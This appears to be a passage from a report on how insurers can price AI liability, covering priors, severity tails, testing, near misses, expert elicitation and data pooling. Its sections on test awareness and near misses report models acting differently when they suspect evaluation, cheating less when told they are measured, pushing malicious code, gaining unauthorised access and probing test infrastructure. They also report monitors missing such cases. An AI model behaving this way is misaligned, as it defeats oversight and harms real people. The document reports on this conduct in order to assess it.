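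Outside information moves the price more than the choice between these priors. The prior for the chemical-plant agent discussed earlier was half a claim in 500 deployment-years, which is the Jeffreys prior with 500 imaginary claim-free years added. After 200 clean deployment-years, the estimated claim rate is 0.07%, and the expected loss under the same limit is about $71,000.

Late claims have the opposite effect. The reinsurer Gen Re's *The Processed Premium Approach for Pricing* weights loss-free years by the share of claims that should have emerged by now. If harmed customers take years to sue, and only 40% of claims would have surfaced so far, the 200 deployment-years count as 80 and every figure in the table is multiplied by 2.5.

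Gesmann (2015), in *Predicting events, when they haven't happened yet*, applied the uniform prior to Longley-Cook's problem. Treating each of five collision-free years as one trial gives a 1/7 chance of a collision in the next year, with a 95% upper limit of 39%, or about four collisions in ten years. That matches the top of Longley-Cook's range, but Longley-Cook worked from general accident data, so the match may be a coincidence. The result also depends on using years as trials. If the same five years count as 60 monthly trials, the estimate rises from 0.14 to 0.19 collisions a year. Both estimates are fairly close to the later rate of 0.18 a year, based on Gesmann's count of 11 collisions with more than 100 deaths in the 60 years after 1955.

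### Stating only part of a belief

A full prior assigns a probability to every possible loss rate, and most experts know far too little to specify one. Researchers developed conservative Bayesian inference (CBI) for safety-critical software such as nuclear protection systems, where testing often shows no failures. The assessor states only a belief that evidence can support, for example 80% confidence that the failure rate is below one in 1,000. Infinitely many priors fit that belief, and CBI finds the one that gives the most pessimistic result after updating on the record.

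Zhao and colleagues worked this out for driverless cars. Say the assessor has confidence θ that the fatality rate meets an engineering target ε, and wants to show that it is no worse than a looser bound p. After n miles without a death, the worst prior contains only two rates. It puts probability θ exactly on the target, the least impressive value that still meets it, and the rest just above p. A much higher rate would be worse for the public, but a clean record would soon make it implausible, whereas a rate just above p is the hardest to tell from an acceptable one. The confidence that the car meets the bound is then

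θe^(−εn) ÷ [θe^(−εn) + (1 − θ)e^(−pn)]

They set p at the human fatality rate and ε a hundred times lower. An assessor who starts with 90% confidence that the car meets its target needs 69 million miles without a death to reach 95% confidence that it is as safe as a human driver. One who starts with 10% confidence needs 476 million. The cautious method can require less driving than RAND's 275 million miles because it counts evidence gathered before the cars reached the road.

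Conservative Bayesian inference (CBI) becomes far more demanding after failures. In an example with 43 deaths and a bound 20% better than human drivers, a uniform prior requires 6.4 billion miles, while CBI requires 78.9 billion, even with 90% initial confidence that the car meets its target. Zhao and colleagues argue that CBI requires more because it removes hidden optimism. But much of the difference comes from their assumption that the rate could be as low as one death in 10^15 miles. The worst-case prior puts the whole 90% at that rate, which makes 43 deaths almost impossible for a car that met its target. Raising the minimum rate a thousandfold cuts the requirement to about 45 billion miles. Salako and Muhammad (2025), in *Conservative Software Reliability Assessments Using Collections of Bayesian Inference Problems*, accept the general point that this kind of conservatism is "relative,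 not absolute", so a prior that is cautious for one claim and one record may not be cautious for another.

An insurer wants an expected loss rate rather than a confidence level, and *Assessing Safety-Critical Systems from Operational Testing* (2020) lists that among the quantities the method can target. With the same 200 clean deployment-years and $100 million limit, an insurer that is 90% confident the loss rate is no higher than 0.1% has a worst-case expected loss of about $120,000. The worst prior puts the other 10% on a rate of about 0.62%. A higher rate would mean larger losses, but the clean record would make it so unlikely that the expected loss would be lower. The worst-case figure is about $239,000 at 50% confidence and about $650,000 at 10%, which is more than the uniform prior gives. However long the clean record becomes, the figure never falls below $100,000, because the insurer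 never claimed that the rate was below 0.1%.

The discount for 90% confidence is large, so the insurer should want to see evidence for that confidence. Zhao and colleagues suggest a simple safety system, separate from the machine learning, that engineers can verify by conventional methods. For a refund agent, this might be a hard cap on refund size. They concede that nobody knows how to justify beliefs strong enough for the extreme reliability people want from driverless cars.

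Recent work has extended the method to cases where a system's surroundings change, a problem AI insurers also have. In the numerical example in *Reusing Operational Evidence After Context Changes* (2026), 1,000 failure-free driving scenarios in an old setting count as much as about 120 in a new one. That ratio depends on the example's assumptions, but reusing the old evidence is better than starting from nothing.

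The other problem is poor records. An autonomous vehicle's safety monitor can fail by braking for no reason or by missing a real danger, but many logs don't record which happened. Salako and Muhammad (2026), in *The Impact of Operational-Data Fidelity when Assessing Safety-Critical Autonomous-Vehicle Software*, found that such logs can lead to dangerously optimistic conclusions even when assessors try to use them conservatively. The same caution is warranted for an AI vendor's error log that doesn't separate a wrongly refused refund from a leaked customer database.

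### Fackler's estimator for loss-free risks

Reinsurers often have to quote for a risk that has had no losses for, say, seven years and resembles nothing else they cover. Michael Fackler, an independent actuary, proposed a method for them in *Rating Without Data* (2009) and developed it in *Premium rating without losses*. The usual estimate of loss frequency is the number of losses N divided by the number of years k. Fackler replaces N with an adjusted number g(N) and does not use a prior.

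He chooses g by listing the properties a sensible price should have. It should never be zero, should rise with every loss, and should approach the ordinary average when losses are plentiful. It should overcharge only a little on average. The first loss should at most double the premium, since a customer who suffers a loss and then a huge increase will probably leave.

These rules nearly settle the answer. If one loss counts as one, and a first loss may at most double the price, then no losses must count as at least one half. So Fackler reaches the Jeffreys figure from a commercial rule. In *Rating without data* (2014) he also considers counting zero losses as 0.89, 1 or 1.27. Applied to the $100 million policy, and ignoring the small amount of extra exposure before a first loss, his options compare with the priors like this:

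| Method | Expected loss after no losses | After one loss |
|---|---|---|
| Jeffreys prior | $250,000 | $750,000 |
| Uniform prior | $500,000 | $1 million |
| Fackler, zero counts as 0.5 | $250,000 | $500,000 |
| Fackler, zero counts as 0.89 | $445,000 | $665,000 |

The lower the starting price, the more it has to rise after a loss. Fackler regards the figure from the uniform prior as too expensive. In his example, a reinsurer covers €100 million of natural-catastrophe losses above the first €50 million, after ten years without a loss. Counting the zero losses as 0.89 of a loss gives a frequency of 8.9% a year and, with an average payment of about €61 million, an expected loss of €5.5 million a year. A loss in the next year raises the expected loss by 36%.

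The method is quick, consistent and easy to audit, but it uses only the loss record. After ten deployment-years without a loss, it would give the refund agent and the chemical-plant agent the same 8.9%, although the outside estimates used earlier were 2% and 0.1%. It also assumes that past years are representative, which an AI agent's may not be after a model change. Keeping customers is a poor reason to limit the increase after a first AI catastrophe, since that loss might show that the whole price was wrong.

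### How large the loss could be

The examples so far have mostly treated severity as known. Fackler thinks the average loss is often much less uncertain than the frequency, and for reinsurance he takes the shape of the severity curve from market experience. No such experience exists for AI, and the shape matters a great deal.

Many kinds of large loss follow a heavy-tailed distribution, in which extreme losses are rare but much more likely than under a bell curve. The standard example is the Pareto distribution. If losses start at a minimum size m, the chance that a loss exceeds x is (m/x)^α. The tail exponent α controls how quickly that chance falls as x grows. Making x ten times larger cuts the chance by a factor of 100 when α is 2, but only by a factor of 10 when α is 1.

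With a policy limit L, the average payment is

m × [1 + (1 − (m/L)^(α−1)) ÷ (α − 1)]

or m × [1 + ln(L/m)] when α is exactly 1. Without a limit, the average loss is αm ÷ (α − 1) if α is above 1. If α is 1 or less, the average is infinite, because the rare huge losses contribute more than everything else combined. For losses that start at $1 million and a limit of $100 million:

| Tail exponent α | Losses above $100 million | Average payment by the insurer | Average loss with no limit |
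|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 1 in 10,000 | $2.0 million | $2 million |
| 1.5 | 1 in 1,000 | $2.8 million | $3 million |
| 1.2 | 1 in 250 | $4.0 million | $6 million |
| 1 | 1 in 100 | $5.6 million | infinite |
| 0.8 | 1 in 40 | $8.6 million | infinite |

The insurer's figure rises about fourfold from the top row to the bottom. An insurer can tolerate this because its limit caps its payout on the largest losses, which it knows least about. Fackler (2025), in *Reinventing Pareto*, makes a related distinction between results that depend mainly on the smaller losses and those, such as the chance of very bad scenarios, that depend heavily on the tail.

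A policy limit caps the insurer's loss but not society's. Society's loss is still finite, but when α is 0.8 its average depends on the assumed maximum. If no event can cost more than $1 trillion, the average loss is about $75 million. If the maximum is $100 trillion, the average is about $195 million. The insurer's expected payment is the same in both cases, so its premium can't be used to decide which maximum is right. The table's value of 0.8 has a precedent in Fackler's catastrophe example, where he calls it very prudent.

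Severity can also matter more than the prior. At a frequency of 0.5%, the expected loss in the earlier table was $500,000 because every loss was assumed to use the full $100 million. If losses instead follow the Pareto curve with α at 1.2, the expected loss is $20,000. These results differ by a factor of 25, while the Jeffreys prior and the rule of three differ by a factor of six. For AI insurance, it therefore seems a mistake to put all the effort into estimating frequency and take the average loss "from somewhere", as in Fackler's procedure.

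### Opinion in numerical form

Some statisticians would refuse to choose a prior in this case. Goldman reports that R. A. Fisher, one of the founders of modern statistics, held that he could not judge the probability of a nuclear bomb accident until one occurred. On this view, a price for an unprecedented loss is only an opinion. Insurers have sometimes partly agreed. Sarason, in *Some Fundamentals of Insurance Statistics*, told actuarial students that pricing an isolated risk for the first time takes a great deal of judgement, and that people accept formulas more readily than freehand curves partly because the judgement in a formula is harder to see.

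The objection is strongest for frontier developers. If ten of them operate for five years without a catastrophe, the uniform prior gives each a 2% annual chance of one. It would give bookbinders the same 2% after 50 company-years without a catastrophe, because the figure depends only on the length of the loss-free record and uses no information about AI. The figure would also halve after five more years without a catastrophe, even if the models became more dangerous.

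That is a good reason not to read such a price as a measurement, but it doesn't justify refusing to state one. An insurer that offers cover has to charge something, and one that declines has also made a judgement about the risk. In the 1950s, Albert Madansky and Fred Iklé at RAND studied the chance of an accidental hydrogen bomb explosion, which had never happened. Madansky reasoned that if the chance per opportunity was, say, one in a million, then 10,000 opportunities over five years would make the chance of at least one explosion about 1%. Nobody could verify the one-in-a-million figure, but according to Goldman, their work still persuaded the US Strategic Air Command to adopt new precautions in 1958.

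Stating the prior also lets a reinsurer or regulator test the price, which they can't do with an underwriter's unexplained quote. An insurer that expects to lose only $20,000 a year on the $100 million policy must believe either that most losses will be far below the limit or that full-limit losses happen about once in 5,000 deployment-years. Its record covers only 200 deployment-years. The reinsurer or regulator can ask which of the two it believes and on what evidence, then recalculate the price assuming a heavier tail or more frequent losses.

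Updating doesn't reduce the prior's proportional effect on the price until a loss occurs. After 2,000 loss-free deployment-years, the expected loss falls to $25,000 under the Jeffreys prior and $50,000 under the uniform prior. The gap has shrunk in dollars, but the uniform prior still gives twice the price, and would continue to do so however long the loss-free record lasted. Ten claims would bring the two estimates within 5% of each other.

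## Tests, near misses and expert judgement as substitutes for claims

The insurer with 200 claim-free deployment-years needed outside information more than the right mathematical prior. For AI, that information comes mostly from testing the system, and sometimes from near misses or expert opinion. Someone then has to convert that evidence into an expected loss.

### From a test result to a price

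For the retailer's refund agent, the conversion is a chain of multiplications:

expected loss = failure rate in testing × use × chance that a failure causes harm × chance that the harm becomes a paid claim × severity

Suppose a tester runs 20,000 simulated conversations and finds 20 serious failures, a rate of 0.1%. The agent handles 200,000 real conversations a year, so the insurer expects 200 failures. Most do no damage, because a clerk notices or the sum is trivial. If one in 200 causes real harm, the insurer expects one harmful failure a year. Many harms never reach an insurer, because the customer doesn't complain or the retailer absorbs the cost. If one in 40 becomes a paid claim, the frequency is 0.025 claims a year, as in the earlier example. At an average payment of $240,000, the expected loss is again $6,000 a year.

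The best estimates and the ranges here are invented, but the ranges are meant to be realistic about what an insurer could know:

| Link | Best estimate | Plausible range | Expected loss if only this link changes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Failure rate in testing | 0.1% | 0.06% to 0.15% | $3,600 to $9,000 |
| Conversations a year | 200,000 | 180,000 to 220,000 | $5,400 to $6,600 |
| Chance a failure causes harm | 0.5% | 0.1% to 2.5% | $1,200 to $30,000 |
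| Chance harm becomes a paid claim | 2.5% | 1% to 6% | $2,400 to $14,400 |
| Average payment | $240,000 | $120,000 to $480,000 | $3,000 to $12,000 |

The chance that a failure causes harm is by far the most uncertain link, and testing provides little evidence about it. If each range covers 95% of the possibilities on a logarithmic scale and the links are independent, the combined range runs from about $800 to $45,000, a factor of 57. Knowing the exact failure rate in testing would reduce that factor only to about 51. Because the range is lopsided, the average expected loss is about $10,200 if the best estimates are medians, so an insurer that multiplied those estimates together would undercharge.

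The actuary can treat the result as an outside estimate in the credibility formula. Excluding severity, the uncertainty in this chain is equivalent to a prior of about 0.64 claims in 16 deployment-years. An insurer covering 1,000 such agents gains 16 deployment-years of exposure in under a week, although the claims take longer to arrive. Test results therefore matter most at the start for refund agents, but they may be nearly all the evidence available on a frontier developer's worst losses.

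*Underwriting the Agent Economy* uses a similar formula, which multiplies severity, probability and exposure, then adjusts for the system's design, its sector and accumulation. It takes the probability from performance evaluations, which measure how often a system fails under expected conditions. Red teaming, in which testers deliberately try to break the system, helps set an upper bound on severity. If red teamers cannot get the refund agent to release customer records, the $3 million leak becomes less likely, though this doesn't prove that a more skilled attacker would fail. The formula's single probability includes the two links that are hardest to estimate but doesn't show them separately.

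To estimate severity, insurers sometimes use the cost of a human misdiagnosis or underwriting error as a proxy for the same mistake by an AI model, according to techUK's *Understanding AI Insurance and the role it plays in AI Assurance* (2025). That works for one mistake, but an AI system can repeat its mistake quickly. Ge and Zhu (2023), in *AI Liability Insurance With an Example in AI-Powered E-diagnosis System*, cite an AI system that takes 0.744 minutes to diagnose from a scan, compared with 3.623 minutes for a doctor. A faulty system can therefore diagnose about five times as many patients in the same time. Their model multiplies the number of users by the loss from known errors plus a separate term for uncertainty about the AI, which they expect to shrink as people learn more.

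Better records could reduce the uncertainty in the middle of the chain. *When Agent Automation Becomes Profitable* (2026) proposes insuring monitored episodes instead of an AI product. An episode is one customer's task together with the log of everything the agent did, and each has an estimate of the assets at stake and the claimable loss. Premiums would then differ between an agent that only reads files and one that moves money, even if both run on the same model.

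### How AI insurers use test results

Armilla is the clearest example of an insurer that relies on testing. Its chief executive, Karthik Ramakrishnan, told Thaler, in *Insurtech Armilla says it can underwrite AI exposure*, that the company can project the probability of a model failing, "which is the source of that risk", without years of claims data. He said Armilla had tested many AI systems and had data on both failures and the losses that might follow. Insurance Thought Leadership's *Insurers Struggle to Price AI Liability Coverage* reports that its underwriting draws on more than 500 evaluations. This is the company's own account. The evaluations can support an estimate of how likely a model is to fail, but Armilla has not shown publicly how well its projected losses match the ones it pays.

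Munich Re insures model performance directly. Its drift cover, aiSure, pays if a model's accuracy falls below an agreed threshold or if the model produces discriminatory outputs. Munich Re's *insure ai* page, also a company's own account, describes protection against performance failures not caused by malicious attacks. To price a performance guarantee, an insurer needs to know how often the model will miss its target and what it has promised to pay, but it doesn't have to guess whether a wrong answer will harm someone who will then sue.

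Certification under AIUC's standard, AIUC-1, involves thousands of adversarial simulations, and the insurer Beazley provides the policies. In Cognitive Revolution's *Underwriting Superintelligence*, AIUC's founders present standards, periodic audits and insurance as one package. *Underwriting the Agent Economy*, whose lead author works at AIUC, recommends repeating technical tests about every quarter and the full audit every year. It also recommends two rounds of auditing, so that a customer can fix defects before the second. Frequent tests make sense because model changes can make old experience nearly worthless, as in the earlier refund example. However, the strongest public case for this method comes from AIUC, which sells it.

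Other insurers use different evidence. Testudo, which also sells AI cover at Lloyd's, bases its underwriting on AI lawsuits, and Cowbell has added AI factors to its cyber ratings. Much of the rest of the market doesn't test the AI. It sells technology companies an ordinary errors-and-omissions policy with an AI endorsement, and sets the price by revenue, headcount, sector and past claims.

Joerg Proeve, a consultant and former insurance executive who wrote the Insurance Thought Leadership article, says he has not seen a public demonstration of every step from a test signal to loss frequency, severity and a portfolio price. He also objects that Armilla and AIUC test the systems they insure, so their evidence isn't independent. He overstates the problem for pricing, because an insurer that misjudges a system pays the resulting claims, but a regulator or reinsurer who wants to rely on the scores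 has more reason to worry. Proeve quotes a harsher verdict from the broker Gallagher Re, that current evaluation methods "were not designed for underwriting and are not fit for that purpose."

Imperfect tests still seem better than unverified answers. Most insurers instead ask applicants about governance, for example whether a human approves large refunds. Cyber insurers took the same approach for years. Applicants said they used multi-factor authentication, but by Proeve's account, half the time they hadn't deployed it properly.

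### Putting measured performance into the contract

Lukasz Szpruch, a mathematician at the University of Edinburgh, and colleagues argued in *Insuring AI* (2025) that insurance can reward safe deployment. *The New Frontier*, by Schneider and Szpruch, describes contract terms that would do this, including a guarantee that pays when accuracy or reliability drops below a threshold, and premiums charged by use, such as per decision. Insurers would also give discounts to firms with transparent testing and effective monitoring, and would charge prohibitive premiums or refuse cover to firms with unaudited systems.

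Charging by use removes much of the uncertainty about exposure. The guarantee needs more care, because a measured score is partly luck. Suppose a vendor guarantees that its agent handles at least 97% of refund requests correctly, and the agent's true accuracy is 98%. If an auditor checks 400 requests each quarter, the measured score will fall below 97% about 6% of the time. The insurer then has more than a one in five chance of paying at least once in a given year, even though the agent's true accuracy is always above the guaranteed level. Checking 4,000 requests each quarter makes these mistaken payouts very rare.

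An accuracy guarantee pays when a model performs worse than promised, while a liability policy pays for harm the model causes to others. An agent can meet a guaranteed accuracy of 98% and still leak a customer database, in which case the guarantee pays nothing. A guarantee best suits a buyer whose losses closely follow accuracy, such as a bank that relies on a model to detect fraud.

*Algorithmic Insurance* (2021) proposes a contract that lets the insurer influence how the AI operates. For a classifier, such as a diagnostic tool, the contract requires the cutoff between a positive and negative result to take into account the cost of each error. In the paper's model, firms with well-calibrated systems gain 7% to 8% from the insurance. Firms with poorly calibrated systems gain up to 105%, because the contract makes them recalibrate.

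Any score that affects a premium gives the customer a reason to manipulate it. *Gaming-Resistant Insurance Contracts for Autonomous AI Agents* (2026) analyses a contract that charges for risky actions but charges nothing when a model fails to respond properly and the system defaults to doing nothing. Under one set of business assumptions, an operator loses about 5,782 units by using a reliable model and only 500 by using a broken one. The operator would prefer the broken model unless each failure carried a fee of about 5,282 units. The same perverse incentive appeared in 45 of the 48 combinations tested.

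### Models that recognise a test

All these methods assume that the AI system behaves in a test roughly as it will in use. This assumption is less safe for AI models than for cars in crash tests, because many current models suspect that they are being tested. *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (2026), from the UK AI Security Institute, reports that a pre-release version of Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5.2 considered that it might be in an alignment evaluation, which checks whether a model behaves as its developer intends, in 96% of cases. OpenAI also says that its newer models can often tell when they are being tested, according to AIAIAI.FYI's *OpenAI says newer models increasingly detect safety tests and adapt their answers* (2026).

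A model can suspect a test and still act as it would anyway, so the 96% doesn't show how often the model behaved differently. The insurer needs to know how much the suspicion changes behaviour. *Fable 5.2 is a Step Change in Situational Awareness* (peralice, 2026) gives a rough idea from a small experiment. In a task designed to tempt models into cheating, Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 cheated 34% of the time, but only 7% of the time when the prompt began with a line saying that the task measured agent behaviour. For the previous version, Fable 5.1, the same line only reduced cheating from 57% to 53%. The author did the work in a couple of days and calls it very tentative.

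If tests of the refund agent understated its failures by the same ratio, its expected loss would be about $29,000 a year instead of $6,000. Running more tests would shrink the margin of error around the measured failure rate without revealing or reducing the bias, so the insurer would become more confident in the wrong number.

Nobody has published a correction factor for a model's awareness that it is being tested. Anthropic's audit of Mythos 5.2 linked this awareness to a concrete choice by the model in 43% of transcripts, up from 36% for Opus 5.5. But Anthropic gives little or no estimate of the effect's size or even its direction, as cheema complains in *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness* (2026).

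Suspecting that it is in a test can also make a model behave worse. During an AISI hacking exercise in July 2026, Claude Mythos 5 tried to get malicious code into a real software project. Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues replayed the situation in simulation in *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour* (2026). The model often reasoned, without a valid basis, that its targets were part of the exercise. It also frequently attacked in situations where it said, when asked directly, that attacking would harm real people. They recommend counting such behaviour as important evidence of misalignment even if the model thinks it is in a simulation. An insurer should probably likewise count bad test results nearly in full and discount good ones.

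XenoSpectrum's *Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 Used Fake Accounts to Push Malicious Code* (2026) reports that newer models did better in the replays, but that Anthropic and AISI disagree about whether this is because of better training or because the models knew they were being tested. An insurer could lower its premium for better training, but shouldn't for a model that has only become better at spotting tests.

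The objection is weaker for ordinary mistakes. An agent that misreads a refund policy will probably misread it whether or not it suspects it is being tested. Tests are least reliable for deliberate misconduct, which matters most for the largest losses and the most capable models.

Anthropic concluded that, as of July 2026, the risk of catastrophic harm from misalignment in its models was low. METR, a research group that evaluates AI models, examined this in *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes, 2026). The reviewers thought the conclusion was probably right, but mainly because the models' capabilities were limited. They called Anthropic's report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment" and were not confident that its methods would detect a higher risk. Their review was fairly lightweight and relied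 only on Anthropic's internal report. Anthropic could have vetoed the review but made no redactions.

If an assessment often misses dangerous models, an insurer learns very little from a "low risk" result that it can use in setting a price. Suppose the insurer initially gives a 10% chance that a model is dangerous, and that a safe model is always rated "low risk". By Bayes' theorem, a "low risk" rating cuts the 10% to about 0.6% if a dangerous model would get that rating 5% of the time, but only to about 6% if it would get it 60% of the time.

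METR's reason for agreeing was that models are not yet very capable, so the estimate may not hold for the next model, which could easily arrive before an annual policy expires. In November, after getting much more access, METR reviewed a different part of the same report. It again agreed that catastrophic risk was low but thought it plausible that the models had already crossed Anthropic's early warning threshold for automated AI research (METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026)).

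### What near misses can add

A near miss happens in real use, so it avoids some of the problems of testing. The US Nuclear Regulatory Commission has analysed near misses since 1979 through its Accident Sequence Precursor programme. When equipment fails but the reactor core survives, analysts model the plant with that equipment out of action and calculate the chance that the remaining safeguards would also have failed. An event counts as a precursor if the resulting chance of core damage is at least one in a million, and as a significant precursor if it is at least one in 1,000.

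In 2002, workers at the Davis-Besse nuclear plant in Ohio found that leaking boric acid had eaten a hole in the reactor vessel's lid, leaving only a thin steel lining to hold the pressure. Analysts at the Nuclear Regulatory Commission put the chance of core damage at about six in 1,000, but a record of accidents would have listed none at Davis-Besse that year.

To estimate an accident rate, the analyst adds up the probabilities that each near miss would have become an accident and divides by reactor-years. Minarick and Kukielka applied this method to US reactors from 1969 to 1979 in *Precursors to Potential Severe Core Damage Accidents* (1982). They screened about 19,400 event reports, found 169 precursors, and estimated between 1.7 and 4.5 severe core-damage accidents per 1,000 reactor-years. The industry's safety institute thought this far too high. The estimate depends on the plant model.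 Operators also usually repair whatever caused a near miss, so an old record can overstate the current danger.

The same calculation applies to the refund agents. Suppose 1,000 of them run for a year without a leak, but 20 times an agent tries to send customer records to a stranger and only the last filter stops it. If that filter fails once in 100 attempts, the near misses imply 0.2 leaks per 1,000 deployment-years. With a $1 million limit, that adds $200 a year to each agent's expected loss. The Jeffreys prior, which uses only the absence of leaks, would give $500.

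The filter's failure rate is the weak point. An attacker who fools the agent may fool the filter with the same trick, whereas a reactor valve doesn't face an opponent. If the filter fails one time in ten, the expected loss is $2,000, yet the filter would still have a 12% chance of stopping all 20 attempts. Insurers therefore need separate tests of the safeguards, including tests by attackers who know how the safeguards work.

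Incident counts also need the right exposure. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) describes four incidents in which its models gained unauthorised access to real outside systems during hacking tests. A final search covered about 481 million transcripts, or one incident per 120 million, but most of those transcripts came from settings where such an incident was unlikely. An earlier search covered about 141,000 transcripts in which Anthropic thought the model could have had internet access, and it found three incidents, or one per 47,000. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026) reports that in AISI's separate tests of Mythos 5, the model took unsanctioned actions affecting real people or organisations in nine of 43 runs, or about one in five. None of these is the rate for an insured deployment, since all three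 come from tests with the usual cyber safeguards off. The four incidents also share a cause, because the same outside partner built the tests and mistakenly left them connected to the internet.

Anthropic's first search also missed a set of transcripts with internet access, including the one that contained the fourth incident. The automated monitor AISI used to look for cheating in its capability tests may also miss cases, so AISI describes its counts as lower bounds (AISI). One case the monitor caught would belong in any AI precursor record. A misconfigured test was impossible to solve, and the model ran code on an outside service to try to get into AISI's testing infrastructure. The attempt set off a security alert and did no damage.

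For an AI record to be usable, near misses would have to be defined before anyone looks at the logs, and someone would have to estimate how many the monitor fails to detect. For each event, the record would show the model version, what the agent was allowed to do, which safeguards failed and which one held. It would also need the total amount of comparable activity, including uneventful days. Deployers could record much of this, and *Underwriting the Agent Economy* already recommends logging near misses and agents' use of tools. It also recommends a voluntary, anonymous government database similar to the one NASA runs for aviation. Companies may still hesitate, because anyone who later sues them could use a well-documented near miss as evidence.

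### Asking experts, and scoring them

Tests and logs cannot measure every link, so someone has to estimate the rest. In structured elicitation, experts state their judgements as probabilities, and a fixed rule combines them.

Roger Cooke's method, from *Experts in Uncertainty* (1991), also checks how reliable the experts are. Each expert answers a set of "seed" questions whose answers the analyst knows, or will soon know, but the expert doesn't. For each question, the expert gives a median and a range that should contain the true answer 90% of the time. A calibration score measures how well the true answers fit those stated probabilities. A second score rewards narrow ranges, because an expert could otherwise score well by giving very wide ones. The expert's weight is the product of the two scores, or zero if their calibration is very poor.

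Suppose two experts estimate the annual chance that an AI agent causes a loss that uses up a $100 million limit, and one says 0.05% while the other says 1%. Averaging their estimates gives an expected loss of $525,000 a year. Suppose each also gave 90% ranges for ten seed questions, and the true answer fell within the first expert's range nine times but within the second's only four times. A well-calibrated expert would score four or fewer about once in 7,000 attempts. Cooke's method would therefore rely almost entirely on the first expert, and the expected loss would fall to about $50,000 a year.

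Good seed questions are easy to find for the refund agent. An analyst could ask how many of last quarter's refunds a human reversed, or what share of customer complaints led to a payment. Seed questions for catastrophes have to be about other subjects, and experts who answer them well may not be good at estimating the risk of a catastrophe.

In *Mapping AI Benchmark Data to Quantitative Risk Estimates Through Expert Elicitation*, Murray, Papadatos and colleagues (2025) tried to link test results to harm. In a pilot study, they gave experts information from Cybench, a set of hacking tasks for AI models, and asked them to estimate probabilities in a cyberattack scenario. They found the approach promising but in need of improvement. It at least addresses this link, which is the most uncertain one and which most AI evaluations ignore.

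The Forecasting Research Institute collected forecasts of biological risk for *Forecasting LLM-enabled Biorisk and the Efficacy of Safeguards* (2025). The median expert put the annual chance of a human-caused epidemic killing more than 100,000 people at 0.3%, rising to 1.5% if AI matched a top team of virologists on a troubleshooting test. Most of the forecasters did not expect AI to reach that level until after 2030, but tests for the same study showed that a model released in April 2025 already had. An insurer using those forecasts would have had a usable figure for how much to raise its risk estimate after such a test result, but would have planned to apply it years too late.

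Disagreement about the most extreme outcomes is larger. In the institute's 2022 tournament, reported in *Forecasting Existential Risks* (2023), the median AI expert gave a 3% chance of human extinction from AI by 2100. The median superforecaster, someone with an excellent record on ordinary forecasting questions, gave 0.38%, about an eighth of the experts' figure. Months of exchanging arguments did little to narrow the gap.

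Scoring the forecasts has not settled the dispute either. When the institute later checked the tournament's short-term questions, it found that both groups had underestimated how fast AI would progress, and that the more accurate forecasters did not hold noticeably different views about the risk from AI. This is discouraging for the use of Cooke's weights on catastrophic AI risk, although short-term questions more closely related to how AI could cause harm might work better.

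A probability of extinction doesn't help an insurer set a price, because there would be no claims to pay. The insurer needs to know the chance that a particular developer will cause, say, a $1 billion insured loss in the coming year, and experts have had much less practice making such estimates. They could start by forecasting losses of $1 million or $10 million, which should happen often enough for someone to check the forecasts against what happened.

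## Pooling data from dissimilar exposures

An insurer that covers several kinds of AI agent can use loss data from one kind to improve its estimates when pricing another. Actuaries call this data pooling. People easily confuse it with risk pooling, in which many insureds or insurers share the payment of losses.

Risk pooling makes an insurer's results more predictable, but it can't correct a wrong price. The following example is adapted from Flo and Rudolf, two entrepreneurs who spent a month planning an AI insurance company and then decided not to start it. An insurer sells flood policies for £100 each. Each policy has a 10% chance of paying £600, so the expected loss is £60. With ten policies, two floods are enough to lose money, and the chance of that is 26%. With 100 independent policies, the chance of losing money falls to about 2%. But suppose the insurer has misjudged the risk and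 the true chance of a flood is 20%. The expected loss is then £120 on a £100 policy, and selling 100 policies instead of ten raises the chance of losing money from 62% to 81%.

Insurers can also pool data without covering each other's losses. The Closed Claims Project combined medical malpractice records to identify better practices, and *Underwriting the Agent Economy* credits it with helping to sharply reduce deaths while insurance became easier to get. The same report recommends that AI insurers build a shared incident database, as cyber insurers did with CyberAcuView. Insurers may want to keep their claims data from competitors, but the report predicts that the advantage of doing so will erode quickly because frontier AI changes so fast, in which case they would give up little by sharing it.

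### What has to be true before pooling

Pooling data from several risks requires them to be exchangeable, meaning that before seeing any claims, the actuary has no information about which is worse. Swapping the risks' labels therefore doesn't change the probabilities. For example, a 1% loss rate for refund agents and 3% for travel-booking agents is exactly as likely as the reverse. Bernardo, a statistician, describes exchangeability as the precise sense in which observations must be "similar" for one to help predict another.

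Exchangeable risks need not be equally dangerous. In 1972 the statistician Oscar Kempthorne objected to treating schools as exchangeable, because records showed they differed widely. *Understanding exchangeability in statistical modeling* (2022), a post on Andrew Gelman's statistics blog, replies that Kempthorne confused "exchangeable" with "identical". An actuary can be sure that AI uses differ greatly and still have no idea which are dangerous.

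Often the actuary does have some idea how the risks differ. The refund agent and the chemical-plant agent from the earlier examples had outside estimates of 2% and 0.1%, so an actuary would not treat them as exchangeable. The actuary can adjust for the known difference first, so that only the remainder has to be exchangeable. *A "Toy" Model for Operational Risk Quantification using Credibility Theory* (2009) does this for bank losses, using scaling factors that experts can set for the relative differences between risks.

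For AI agents, the most useful known difference is probably what the agent has permission to do. *Insurance of Agentic AI* (Zhu, 2026) proposes basing prices on whether an agent can start payments, contact outsiders, change live software, approve or reject applications, or control machinery. Suppose an insurer judges that agents that can move money cause twice as many claims as agents that only draft text. It can count each deployment-year of a money-moving agent as two standard deployment-years. If money-moving agents produce eight claims in 400 deployment-years, their rate is then 1% per standard deployment-year instead of 2%, and the insurer compares that 1% with the drafting agents' rate.

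With enough data, a regression can estimate such factors. Campo and Antonio (2022), in *Insurance pricing with hierarchically structured data*, tested this on workplace injury insurance, where employers are naturally grouped by industry. Adding facts about each company to the industry groupings improved the predictions. An AI insurer with ten claims can't fit such a regression, so it will have to set its factors by judgement, and a wrong factor will distort every price that depends on it.

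### Four uses and ten claims

In 1970, Hans Bühlmann and Erwin Straub published the standard method for pooling groups of different sizes. It uses the credibility weight derived earlier, Z = n ÷ (n + k), with each group's exposure as n. The outside estimate now comes from the groups themselves.

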